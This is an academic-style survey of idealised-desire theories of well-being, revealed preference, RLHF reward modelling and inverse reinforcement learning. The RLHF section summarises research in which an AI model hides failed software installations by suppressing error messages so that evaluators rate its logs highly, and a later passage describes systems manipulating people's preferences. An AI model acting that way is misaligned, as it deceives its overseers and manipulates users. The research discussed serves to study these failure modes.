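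Railton's theory handles temptation better than Brandt's because it asks what a person's fully informed self would advise, but this creates a problem when the person's options are limited. The tenant who can afford only a damp flat is again an example. Her fully informed self knows that longing for a dry one will make her miserable without getting her one, and so might want her not to want it. Yet a dry flat would surely be good for her. Railton can avoid this result by asking what the adviser would want her to have if she could have it, and treating the usefulness of the longing as a separate matter.

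Railton admits that the adviser may be unable to put his own wants aside when he imagines being in the place of the person he advises. Railton compares this to a problem of measurement, because asking someone about his preferences tends to alter them, and giving him every fact might alter them a great deal.

On Railton's account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of ordinary facts about him, including his dehydration, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, not because the adviser wants them. Railton compares the adviser's view to a physicist's estimate of how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate. An ideally informed physicist would put the chance at one in five because that is the actual chance.

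Lonnie's case is easy because he already wants to feel well and is wrong only about how. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks about things that are good in themselves. David, also miserable abroad, is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how we could tell that the ideal David would want him to go. If we can't tell, Zhuang thinks the account may rest on an unexplained desire and become circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If David would come to love music only once he was fully informed, the actual David may feel nothing when he hears it, and it is odd to say the festival would be good for him.

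Railton can answer this last point, because the adviser takes account of the tastes David has and those he could acquire, and so would recommend the festival only if David would enjoy it or could learn to. The charge of circularity is also weaker than it looks, since there can be a fact about what David would want even if no observer knows it. A practical problem remains, because an observer can explain to Lonnie what milk does to a dehydrated stomach but has no similar explanation to give David about music.

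### Why idealise at all?

Most of these theories are subjectivist. A subjectivist about well-being holds that something is good for a person because that person has the right sort of desire for it. David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), argues that subjectivists have no good reason to prefer idealised desires to actual ones.

Enoch asks what ideal conditions are supposed to improve if, as subjectivists say, desire makes things good rather than detecting goodness that was already there. He illustrates the problem with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that the watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a weak battery could make the reading wrong. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless.

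Subjectivists could answer that idealising gives the right results, since it no longer counts milk as good for Lonnie. Enoch grants the results but thinks a theory without other support is merely a patch. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch rejects this defence too. He thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in values that exist independently of desire. He allows that subjectivists are in a better position if they openly propose to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel replies that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories in that spirit.

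Sobel's own answer is that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing itself. For example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She wants the marriage as she imagines it. Full information would show her what the marriage would really be like, and Sobel thinks that only a desire formed in response to the real thing should have authority.

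He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps are justified because they help her taste each flavour as it is, so the testers need no view about which one should win. There is an independent fact for the procedure to get right, as Enoch requires, but it is a fact about what the ice cream is like, not about its value.

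Enoch also argues that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, because they want a person's good to be connected to him as he is. Sobel replies that people don't feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse to ask because the desires they would form from the answers are not yet theirs.

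Sobel gives a good reason for telling the chooser what an option is like, but less reason for the other conditions philosophers have added, such as a calm mood. He also accepts that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it can't forecast accurately, which many defenders of these theories would find uncomfortable. Enoch was not persuaded and wrote a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

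Donald Hubin proposed a more modest theory, which Sobel discusses. It counts only the things a person already wants for their own sake and uses information solely to find the means to them. Lonnie wants to feel well, so he should have clear liquids. This theory does without hypothetical desires, but it has nothing to offer someone who would come to want something new for its own sake if she knew what it was like. (Enoch objects to Hubin as well, because he too has to explain why some actual desires count and others don't.)

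### Can one mind hold all the lives?

Long before he defended the forecast against Enoch, Sobel had doubted that anyone could have one. His argument in Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), runs roughly as follows:

1. To compare two lives fairly, a chooser must know what each would be like for the person living it.
2. What some experiences are like depends on not having had others.
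3. A chooser who has had all the experiences is therefore no longer able to have some of them as that person would.
4. So no single chooser can know what all the lives would be like.

A person's first kiss illustrates the second step. She might have had it with any of several people, and the ideal chooser has to know what each of those first kisses would have been like. After experiencing a few of them, the chooser can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general claim that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this claim to the complaint that John Rawls's hypothetical chooser, who picks principles of justice without knowing his own place in society, is too detached from any particular life to choose.

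*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view", which would have to include how things look to a woman who has chosen the religious life and how they look to her in various secular lives. Her values may differ between these lives. After twenty years in a convent, she may find silence full of meaning and a career trivial, while in a secular life she may find the silence empty. A chooser who knows both points of view still needs a point of view from which to compare them. If she adopts the nun's, she favours the convent. If she adopts neither, it is unclear whose values she is using, or why the actual woman should care about the result.

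A defender could have the chooser live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, so that she experiences each first kiss as her first. At the end she recovers all the memories. This preserves first experiences but does not solve Rosati's problem, because the woman who remembers every life is a new person with her own reactions, and she may remember life in the convent as a visitor would.

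Another reply limits the account to narrower judgements. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to have lived many lives to know that milk will upset Lonnie's stomach. Many useful judgements compare options that differ in only one or two respects, and a person can often get the information for these without becoming someone else. The objection therefore weakens the idea of a best life for a person much more than it weakens ordinary advice. But someone who accepts this reply gives up the claim that full information defines a person's good in general.

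Rosati also doubts that the informed self would have authority over the actual one. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, her first argument starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what he cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains part of the criticism: a full-information account identifies a person with her current motivations, but she may have an ideal of the kind of person to be that conflicts with them. Beaulieu replies that the person's ideals can count among her motivations, so the informed self would start with them too. This helps if her ideals are fairly clear. But if she wants both to be devout and to be free of all authority, counting both wants as motivations doesn't determine which should prevail.

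Loeb (1995) traces the difficulty with full-information theories to the two intuitions that make them appealing, and argues that no single theory can do justice to both. One is that a person's good must be able to motivate him.

### How the facts are presented

J. David Velleman argues in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that a person can represent the same fact in different words, in pictures or in other ways, and that a desire might survive one representation but not another. If so, there is no single answer to what a person would want after facing the facts, even if he could take in all of them.

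For example, a surgeon could tell a patient that ninety out of a hundred people are alive a year after an operation, or that ten out of a hundred are dead. The information is the same, but the patient might want the operation after hearing the first description and refuse it after hearing the second. Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't settle which description to use, because either can be made vivid, the first with a photograph of a family picnic and the second with a photograph of a grave.

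The surgeon could give both sentences and show both pictures, as a sensible patient would ask. This removes the crudest effects of wording, but the surgeon still has to decide how long to spend on each and which to give last. Sobel's ice cream test suggests a better reply, that a good representation shows what it would be like to live through the outcome. This rules out setting a film of a dull but painless recovery to frightening music.

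The reply works less well for facts that the chooser will never live through. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He would donate the money if he imagined those lives more vividly, but a piano dealer might ask him to imagine the piano just as vividly. None of Denny's own experiences would show him how vividly to picture strangers, so he can't use Sobel's standard to judge whether he has pictured them correctly.

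### The quiet life and the public life

In a footnote, Railton suggests that we can work out what a fully informed person would want by adding a little information at a time, since we often know how one new belief would change someone's desires. He notes that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, and calls this condition "a big 'if'".

Anna, who works in an insurance office, could take over a bookbinding workshop in the country or stand for election in her city. She decides to spend a year on each before choosing.

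If she goes to the workshop first, she is restless for a month and then starts to enjoy working on one thing all day without interruption. When she then spends her year in politics, the meetings seem to her to break up the day, and she chooses the workshop. If she starts in politics, she gets used to people needing her. She makes a telephone call that saves a family's home. When she then gets to the workshop, she feels useless in the quiet, and she chooses politics.

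The usual reasons for discounting a choice don't apply to either of these, since both options remain open to Anna and she isn't giving in to a passing impulse. The Anna who began in the workshop knows only what politics is like for someone who already loves quiet, so she may seem to lack some information. Suppose, then, that each Anna also gets a complete and vivid account of how the other order would have gone. The bookbinder learns that she would have become a contented politician. She may take this as a sign that her love of quiet is an accident, or she may think she had a lucky escape. She knows all the facts in either case, but she can't determine from them which response is right.

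The testers in the ice cream example could vary the order to stop one flavour from affecting the next, because a glass of water restores the palate. Nothing can return Anna to how she was before her year of quiet, because the year has changed what she cares about as well as her ability to perceive something else.

One could try to combine the two verdicts. Let each Anna score both lives out of ten:

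| Order of the two years | Quiet life | Public life |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop first | 8 | 5 |
| Politics first | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |

The public life wins by two points. But the scores only describe how each Anna compares her own options, and nothing shows that a point is worth the same to both. The quiet life wins by 16 + 4 = 20 to 10 + 9 = 19 if one point from the Anna who began in the workshop is worth two of the other's. We could not work out which scale to use by learning more about what either of them prefers.

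Railton allows that an adviser may find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several lives are equally good for the person. He thinks this makes the theory pluralistic without weakening it. But Anna's case is different, because each version of her clearly prefers one life to the other, and the theory gives conflicting advice depending on which version counts as the adviser.

### Choosing between idealisations

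Carlsmith argues that this sort of conflict may be widespread. An idealisation procedure starts with a person whose desires, habits and intuitions are a jumble, and is supposed to turn them into consistent values. There is no separate record of the person's true values to check the result against. If two procedures give different results, a subjectivist can't say that one has distorted the person's values without some way to pick the right procedure.

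Carlsmith considers three ways of picking an idealisation procedure. The first is to look for one that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but it won't settle conflicts between things a person values for their own sake. If Anna can't work out from her limited knowledge how to weigh quiet against usefulness, he sees no reason to think she could with more of the same kind of knowledge. Adding conditions such as empathy or a cool head introduces value judgements that also need defending.

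One could instead use the procedure for reflection that the person now favours. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI, partly does this by appealing to what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be. But a person may be undecided or mistaken about how to reflect. Some people would choose a form of reflection that locked in their present beliefs before they had learned much.

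One could also use the procedure that he would favour once idealised. This is circular, and nearly any procedure can pass the test. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he would call this brainwashing, but afterwards he would say that the novel had opened his eyes. Each Anna would likewise approve of the order that produced her.

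A defender can hope that reasonable procedures will converge. The two Annas might agree after ten years in each life instead of one. This is partly an empirical question, and no one has shown that they would. A defender can also accept some disagreement. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Similarly, if both Annas are glad to have left the insurance office, Anna has a good reason to leave it, even though they disagree about where she should go next.

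This reply keeps much of the theory, since it gives a person's idealised selves authority where they agree and explains how someone can be wrong about his own good. Where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose, and that choosing partly makes him someone who holds one set of values or the other. Carlsmith treats his hypothetical selves as advisers he is free to ignore. On his view, someone acting on Anna's behalf could not work out the answer in advance by simulating her reflection, however accurately, because there may be no answer until she chooses.

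## How preferences are inferred from observed choices, and what the inference leaves open

If nothing settles what Anna would want until she chooses, an observer who wants to serve her could infer her preferences from what she does. Economists have developed methods for this since the 1930s, and AI researchers have adapted them. All of these methods need an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want.

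### The case for relying on choices

*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) criticises revealed preference but also explains that it is hard to replace because choices contain fine detail about how each person wants to live. If a woman buys a £4 coffee every morning and stops when the price reaches £5, the café owner learns more about what the coffee is worth to her than he would by asking whether she likes it.

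People also make choices in almost every part of life, and they face trade-offs that they could avoid in a survey. Edelman calls the resulting priorities "battle-tested". They combine everything the chooser cares about, from morality to whims. A guest deciding whether to leave a party weighs her tiredness against good manners and the babysitter's last bus, and a questionnaire would probably leave out the bus. She doesn't need to be good at explaining her reasons. Other people can also check what someone chose by looking at purchase histories and voting records.

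There is also a political argument for relying on revealed preferences. If people know best about their own lives, an official who replaces their choices with what they would supposedly want imposes his own values on them. The philosopher in *Republic* IX does something similar when he ranks the merchant's life last, a judgment that someone relying on revealed preferences would leave to the merchant.

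Gabriel mentions some advantages for AI in particular. A system that learned from behaviour could react to new situations without waiting for instructions. It could also become sensitive to the preferences of people other than its user, and so avoid doing things that nobody wanted.

### Samuelson's consistency condition

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, then on Samuelson's approach she has revealed a preference for the first. His 1938 condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that she not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

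To put this in symbols, let p·x be the total cost of basket x at prices p. If she buys x at prices p, and y would have cost no more, then

p·x ≥ p·y.

If she buys y on another day, at prices q, then x must have been too expensive for her that day:

q·x > q·y.

For example, pears cost £2 and apples £1 in the first week, and she buys four pears and one apple for £9. She could have bought one pear and four apples for £6. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys one pear and four apples for £9, although the first week's basket would now cost only £6. She has broken the condition, and if she always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

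Her values may still be consistent. Perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality and wanted the better fruit both times. Her beliefs about the fruit would then have changed with the prices, and the condition does not account for beliefs.

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how later economists extended the test. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker applied it to chains of choices, so that someone who reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z must not reveal a preference for z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat took the realistic case in which an economist has only a limited list of purchases, and proved that the purchases pass a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test exactly when some utility function ranks each purchase as the best the shopper could afford. An economist can therefore use prices and quantities alone to test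 whether someone behaves like a utility maximiser.

Choices can be consistent and still rest on a false belief. A man who buys a useless supplement every month because he thinks it protects his heart can pass Afriat's test for decades. The utility function that fits his purchases will give the supplement a high value, though he wants it only to protect his heart.

### From choice frequencies to reward scores

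People asked to compare the same two chatbot answers often disagree, and one person may pick differently on different days. Developers therefore use a model in which preferences only make some choices more likely than others. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score r, called its reward, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is

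P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A leads by 1 point, it is 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. An observer who knows how often people choose A can reverse the formula to find the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)).

The reward model in RLHF is a neural network. For each comparison, developers use the formula to turn the scores of the two answers into P, the probability of the choice the rater actually made. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising a penalty, −ln P, summed over all the comparisons. The penalty is 0.47 if the network scores the chosen answer half a point higher (P = 62 percent) and 0.97 if it scores the rejected answer half a point higher (P = 38 percent),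 so training tends to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. Statisticians call this logistic regression. Once trained, the network can also score answers that nobody has compared.

AI researchers often multiply the gap in value between two options by a number, β, for how reliably people choose the better one. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, choices are random when β is zero and approach perfect maximisation as β grows. Researchers can infer only β times the gap from how often people choose each option. If people choose A 80 percent of the time, they may prefer it mildly and choose reliably, or prefer it strongly and choose less reliably. Or eight people in ten may firmly prefer A and the other two firmly prefer B, with nobody making mistakes.

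This model treats errors as random, so they average out over many choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many human errors are systematic. People overrate small probabilities, for instance, and react differently to the same option when someone describes it as a loss. These errors don't average out, and a reward model that assumes random error will count them as preferences.

### When a hidden defect comes to light

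The numbers in this example are invented. A shop sells two televisions, A and B. A costs more, but most shoppers think it has 8K resolution, and 80 percent of shoppers choose A over B. The fitted gap between A and B is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39, and a reward model trained on these choices ranks A above B.

The shop then discloses that A doesn't have 8K, and only 30 percent of shoppers now choose it. The gap becomes ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so a model trained on the new choices ranks B above A, though the shoppers may want exactly what they wanted before. More data from before the disclosure would have made the model's estimate of 1.39 more precise without revealing the problem.

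To see what has changed, write the gap as

r(A) − r(B) = p × v − c,

where p is the chance, in the shoppers' opinion, that A has 8K, v is what 8K is worth to them, and c is how much worse A is than B in other respects, such as price. Before the disclosure, an observer knows only that p × v − c = 1.39. That is one equation with three unknowns, and very different shoppers satisfy it:

| Shoppers | p | v | c | Choose A, told nothing | Choose A, told it lacks 8K | Choose A, told it has 8K |
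|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, with a moderate interest in 8K | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.85 | 80% | 30% | 87.5% |
| Doubtful, but very keen on 8K | 0.4 | 5.6 | 0.85 | 80% | 30% | 99% |
| Indifferent to 8K, and like A for other reasons | any | 0 | −1.39 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the shop's chatbot has only the first frequency, it can't tell these groups apart, though it should advise them differently. Suppose a third television certainly has 8K but costs so much that its drawbacks compared with B come to 4. The trusting shoppers should still buy B, since 2.8 − 4 is negative, but the keen ones should buy the third set, since 5.6 − 4 is positive.

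An experimenter could separate belief from value by telling one group that A lacks 8K and another that A has it. In the first group p is 0, so the gap is −c. If 30 percent choose A, then c is 0.85. In the second group p is 1, so the gap is v − c. If seven in eight choose A, the gap is ln 7 = 1.95, and v is 2.8. The experimenter can then use the original 80 percent to work out that shoppers who were told nothing put the chance of 8K at 0.8.

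This works only if shoppers believe the announcement and it changes only p. A shopper who learns that A lacks 8K may suspect the maker of hiding other faults, which would raise c as well as lower p. The experimenter would then overestimate how much she cares about resolution. Asking shoppers what they believe about A is a cheaper way to estimate p, but it relies on what people say as well as what they do.

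### Raters who see only part of the work

Evaluators of AI face the same problem when they can't see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install graphics software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

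An evaluator who sees a clean log, one without errors, doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user won't know to fix it. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure, he values the clean log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. He therefore prefers it to a log with an error, and the training rewards the assistant for hiding failures. If he put the chance at 90 percent, he would value the clean log at −5.4 and prefer the visible error.

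In general, the evaluator's choices depend on the average value of everything he thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely he thinks each possibility is. Standard RLHF treats this average as the value of what actually happened, so it trains the AI to do work that looks good to the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, an AI that behaves in the way that looks best to evaluators will show one or both of two faults whenever a different behaviour would be best. One is deceptive inflation, in which the AI makes evaluators overestimate its work more than they would if it behaved in the best way, and gets a better apparent score.

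The other fault is overjustification, in which the AI does too much to prove that it did well. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and a suspicious evaluator takes this to mean that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to print a long report that the user doesn't want. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

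They then suppose that the developer knows exactly what evaluators believe when they see each log and can correct for it, as when p is known in the television example. In the case of the silent log, this is enough for the evaluator's choices to determine the value of every outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect what the AI should do. In the case of the discarded errors, the choices still reveal only the average value of two outcomes, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. A reward model could give the version with discarded errors an extremely high value and still fit all the data.

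Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators in four versions of these examples. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, since their theory implied that the data did not determine the answer.

These are very small examples, and in real use nobody knows evaluators' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the result, provided the data would determine the result if the beliefs were known exactly. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody has a complete set of beliefs about everything happening inside a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features they care about, or combining partial checks that take little effort with some full checks that take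 more. Having evaluators give ratings in hindsight can also let them see more.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

People mostly act over time, with each action affecting what they can do next, rather than choosing between two items. In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a system works out how to behave to earn as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the person's behaviour is the best possible for their reward.

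Suppose a woman walks to work along the river every day, and the river path is both the quickest and the quietest route. A reward for speed, a reward for quiet, or any mixture of the two would explain her behaviour perfectly.

Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), give three reasons why many rewards fit the same behaviour. First, if every action earned the same reward, any behaviour would be optimal, including the observed behaviour. Second, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Third, the person may never have been in a situation where the remaining candidate rewards would lead her to act differently. For example, if a woman's quickest route is also her quietest, her choice of that route doesn't show whether she values speed or quiet.

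Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and propose picking the reward on which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the program an answer, but it isn't evidence that the woman cares that much about her route. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons.

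Seeing the same person in different circumstances can help. If the river path floods, the woman may take a fast road full of lorries or a slow lane through the park, and her choice will show whether she cares more about speed or a pleasant route. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies how observers can narrow down the reward of someone who acts with some randomness, using behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under the same reward but a different rate of discounting the future. With real people, observers mostly have to wait for circumstances to change. Gabriel notes that some rare situations, such as emergencies, are also among the most morally important.

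*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that an AI using these methods often doesn't need to know the exact reward, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a particular application. A navigation app can recommend the river path without knowing why the woman likes it. But an AI advising the city on whether to replace the path with a faster, noisier road would need to know why she likes it.

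### Values and errors together

Ng and Russell's method assumes that people act optimally, and the models behind RLHF assume that people's errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her reasoning and biases.

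An observer sees only a person's behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. Any reward function will fit, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. In the case of the woman on the river path, by contrast, a flood could provide the missing evidence.

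Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. They describe three explanations that are almost as short as a bare description of the behaviour. Applied to the smoker who wishes he didn't smoke, they are:

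- He wants nothing, and just behaves in this way.
- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he does, and he is perfectly rational.
- At every moment he wants to avoid doing exactly what he does, and he is perfectly irrational.

Most people would say instead that he values his health, enjoys smoking and gives too much weight to the next ten minutes. That explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each of his errors is. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and errors would have to include many such details, so a program that selects short explanations would probably reject it.

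If the observer takes a sensible explanation of the smoker's behaviour and reverses everything he wants, and also reverses the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what he wants, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, so the observer can't use simplicity to tell whether the smoker values his health or wants to be ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three odd explanations are among the simplest and that the reversed one is about as simple as the original. For the proofs, they assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward take only a few lines. They also argue that a sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones, but they leave this as a conjecture because they have no formal definition of "sensible".

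Their example of how to learn more is a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat Alice's, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, and two aims that are exact opposites in this situation could each explain why. Perhaps she wants Bob's money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

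An observer who could see how Alice decided might be able to tell what she wanted. If she had estimated her chances from the cards, she would seem to want the money, and if she had studied Bob's manner, she would seem to want him to win. But the observer would have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that also requires interpretation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. It rules out the reversed explanation, but it treats the smoker's systematic weakness as a preference for smoking.

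A less drastic assumption is that people make errors of particular kinds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. An observer who expects this bias can explain why a man keeps no cigarettes at home but buys them when he passes a shop. If the observer leaves out some bias, though, its effects will again look like preferences. An observer could instead start by assuming that people are nearly rational, and depart from this only as far as their behaviour requires. People also often agree in their judgements of one another's mistakes, and an observer could use these judgements too.

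The result matters in practice because people disagree about how to explain choices. They can dismiss the most extreme explanations, such as that the smoker wants to be ill, but they disagree about whether someone who smokes knowingly is making a mistake or has different priorities from theirs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

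This weakens the political argument for revealed preference. If someone has to decide which choices are mistakes, the method depends on an official's judgement after all. Taking every choice at face value doesn't avoid this, because it means deciding that nobody makes mistakes.

The problem gets worse if an AI can influence the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they like the products. Calling this manipulation requires a view of what people wanted that doesn't come from what they did afterwards. If the AI assigns even a small probability to people's true values being whatever they pursue after it has influenced them, its best strategy by its own estimate may be to give them aims that are very easy to satisfy.

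### Objections to giving choices authority

Even if an observer could infer someone's preferences correctly, that would not settle whether an AI should act on them. Gabriel says it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority here. In a passage from his 1938 paper that Edelman quotes, Samuelson warned that nothing he had said touched on welfare economics, the study of what makes people better off.

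Sen developed the distinction between choice and welfare. Edelman cites him on commitment, in which people set their own goals aside, for instance to follow a social rule. A woman might go to a colleague's leaving dinner out of duty when she would be happier at home. An AI that treated her choice as a measure of her welfare would infer that the dinner was good for her and look for more such dinners.

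A defender can answer that he wants to learn her values, not measure her welfare. Her sense of duty is one of her values, and her choice reflects it, whereas a measure of enjoyment would leave it out. This answer seems right if she accepts the duty, but less convincing if she goes only because her manager would hold her absence against her.

In a similar case from Edelman, Janet takes a miserable job because her children would otherwise go hungry. If she was looking for any job that would feed them, Edelman thinks she prefers a better situation, not that employer. He proposes asking people what they were looking for when they chose, and counting only the choices that express their values. He admits that this requires more introspection than recording purchases does and is much harder to verify.

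Gabriel raises three problems. The first is that people prefer things that harm them, because they don't know the effects, are addicted, discount the future severely or want to hurt themselves. A defender of revealed preferences has to answer these cases separately. If a person lacks information, the AI can provide it and see whether they choose differently. An addict may reveal more than one preference. A man who buys cigarettes may also buy nicotine patches, and the defender can give the patches more weight because the man bought them when he wasn't craving a cigarette. That is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, not something inferred from the purchases. If someone knowingly wants to hurt themselves, the defender can only say that an AI may learn what a person wants without helping them get it.

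The second problem is that some preferences are about other people. Some people want to control how others behave in private, including their sexuality, and some want others to suffer or fail. If an AI counts these preferences automatically, it may restrict other people's freedom or make them unhappy.

The defender can again separate learning a preference from acting on it, and have the AI count only what people want for their own lives. But it isn't always obvious which preferences those are. A man who wants his neighbour to stop playing the drums at midnight has a preference about both his neighbour's conduct and his own sleep. Deciding which of these the AI should count requires the sort of judgement that revealed preference was supposed to avoid.

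The last problem Gabriel raises is that people adapt their preferences to poor circumstances, as the tenant in the damp flat may do. He worries that an AI could learn from choices that reflect entrenched discrimination. Suppose women in a town apply only for low-paid jobs because local employers have always turned them down for better ones. A recruitment site that learns from their applications will show them more low-paid jobs and give them even less reason to apply for others.

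The defender can reply that an observer should record people's options as well as their choices. Samuelson's condition already requires this, because it compares only baskets that the shopper could afford. Once an observer knows the tenant's options, her choices may even show that what she says is wrong. She may say in a survey that she doesn't mind the damp, then move as soon as a dry flat becomes available at the same rent. An AI could show people better options and learn from what they do next.

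This reply fails if she has adapted so completely that she turns down the dry flat. The defender may say that we should respect her decision, because everyone's circumstances shape what they want and it would be insulting to discount only the wants of the poor. That is a good reason not to move her against her will, but it doesn't show that the damp flat is better for her. She would make the same choice whether she was content there or had given up hoping for anything else.

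## Comparisons of informed and uninformed people

In the television example, an experimenter could separate what shoppers believed from what they valued by telling some of them the truth about the set. Economists and political scientists have made similar comparisons with real people. Some compare experts with everyone else, and others follow the same people before and after they learn something.

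### Pharmacists and headache remedies

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same active ingredient, dosage and directions. People who bought Bayer may have had good reasons, such as trusting its packaging or safety, or they may have wrongly thought it worked better. To find out which, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues looked at what pharmacists and doctors buy for themselves (*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, 2015).

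"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" uses data from a panel of American households who scanned the barcodes of their shopping between 2004 and 2011. Panel members also reported their occupations and tried to pick the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies from a list. The average respondent got 59 percent right, nurses 85 percent, pharmacists 89 percent and physicians 90 percent. People counted as informed if they knew the ingredients or had a job that usually brings such knowledge.

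National brands made up 26 percent of the headache pills that the average household bought, but only 8.5 percent of those bought by households whose main shopper was a pharmacist.

These groups also differ in income. Richer households buy fewer store brands, so the high incomes of doctors and pharmacists tend to hide any effect of their knowledge. The researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics, and compared purchases in the same chain, area and quarter of the year. In a sample of 39,555 households, those whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician were then 15 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand. In a smaller sample, a shopper who knew all the ingredients was 19 percentage points more likely to buy one than a shopper who knew none.

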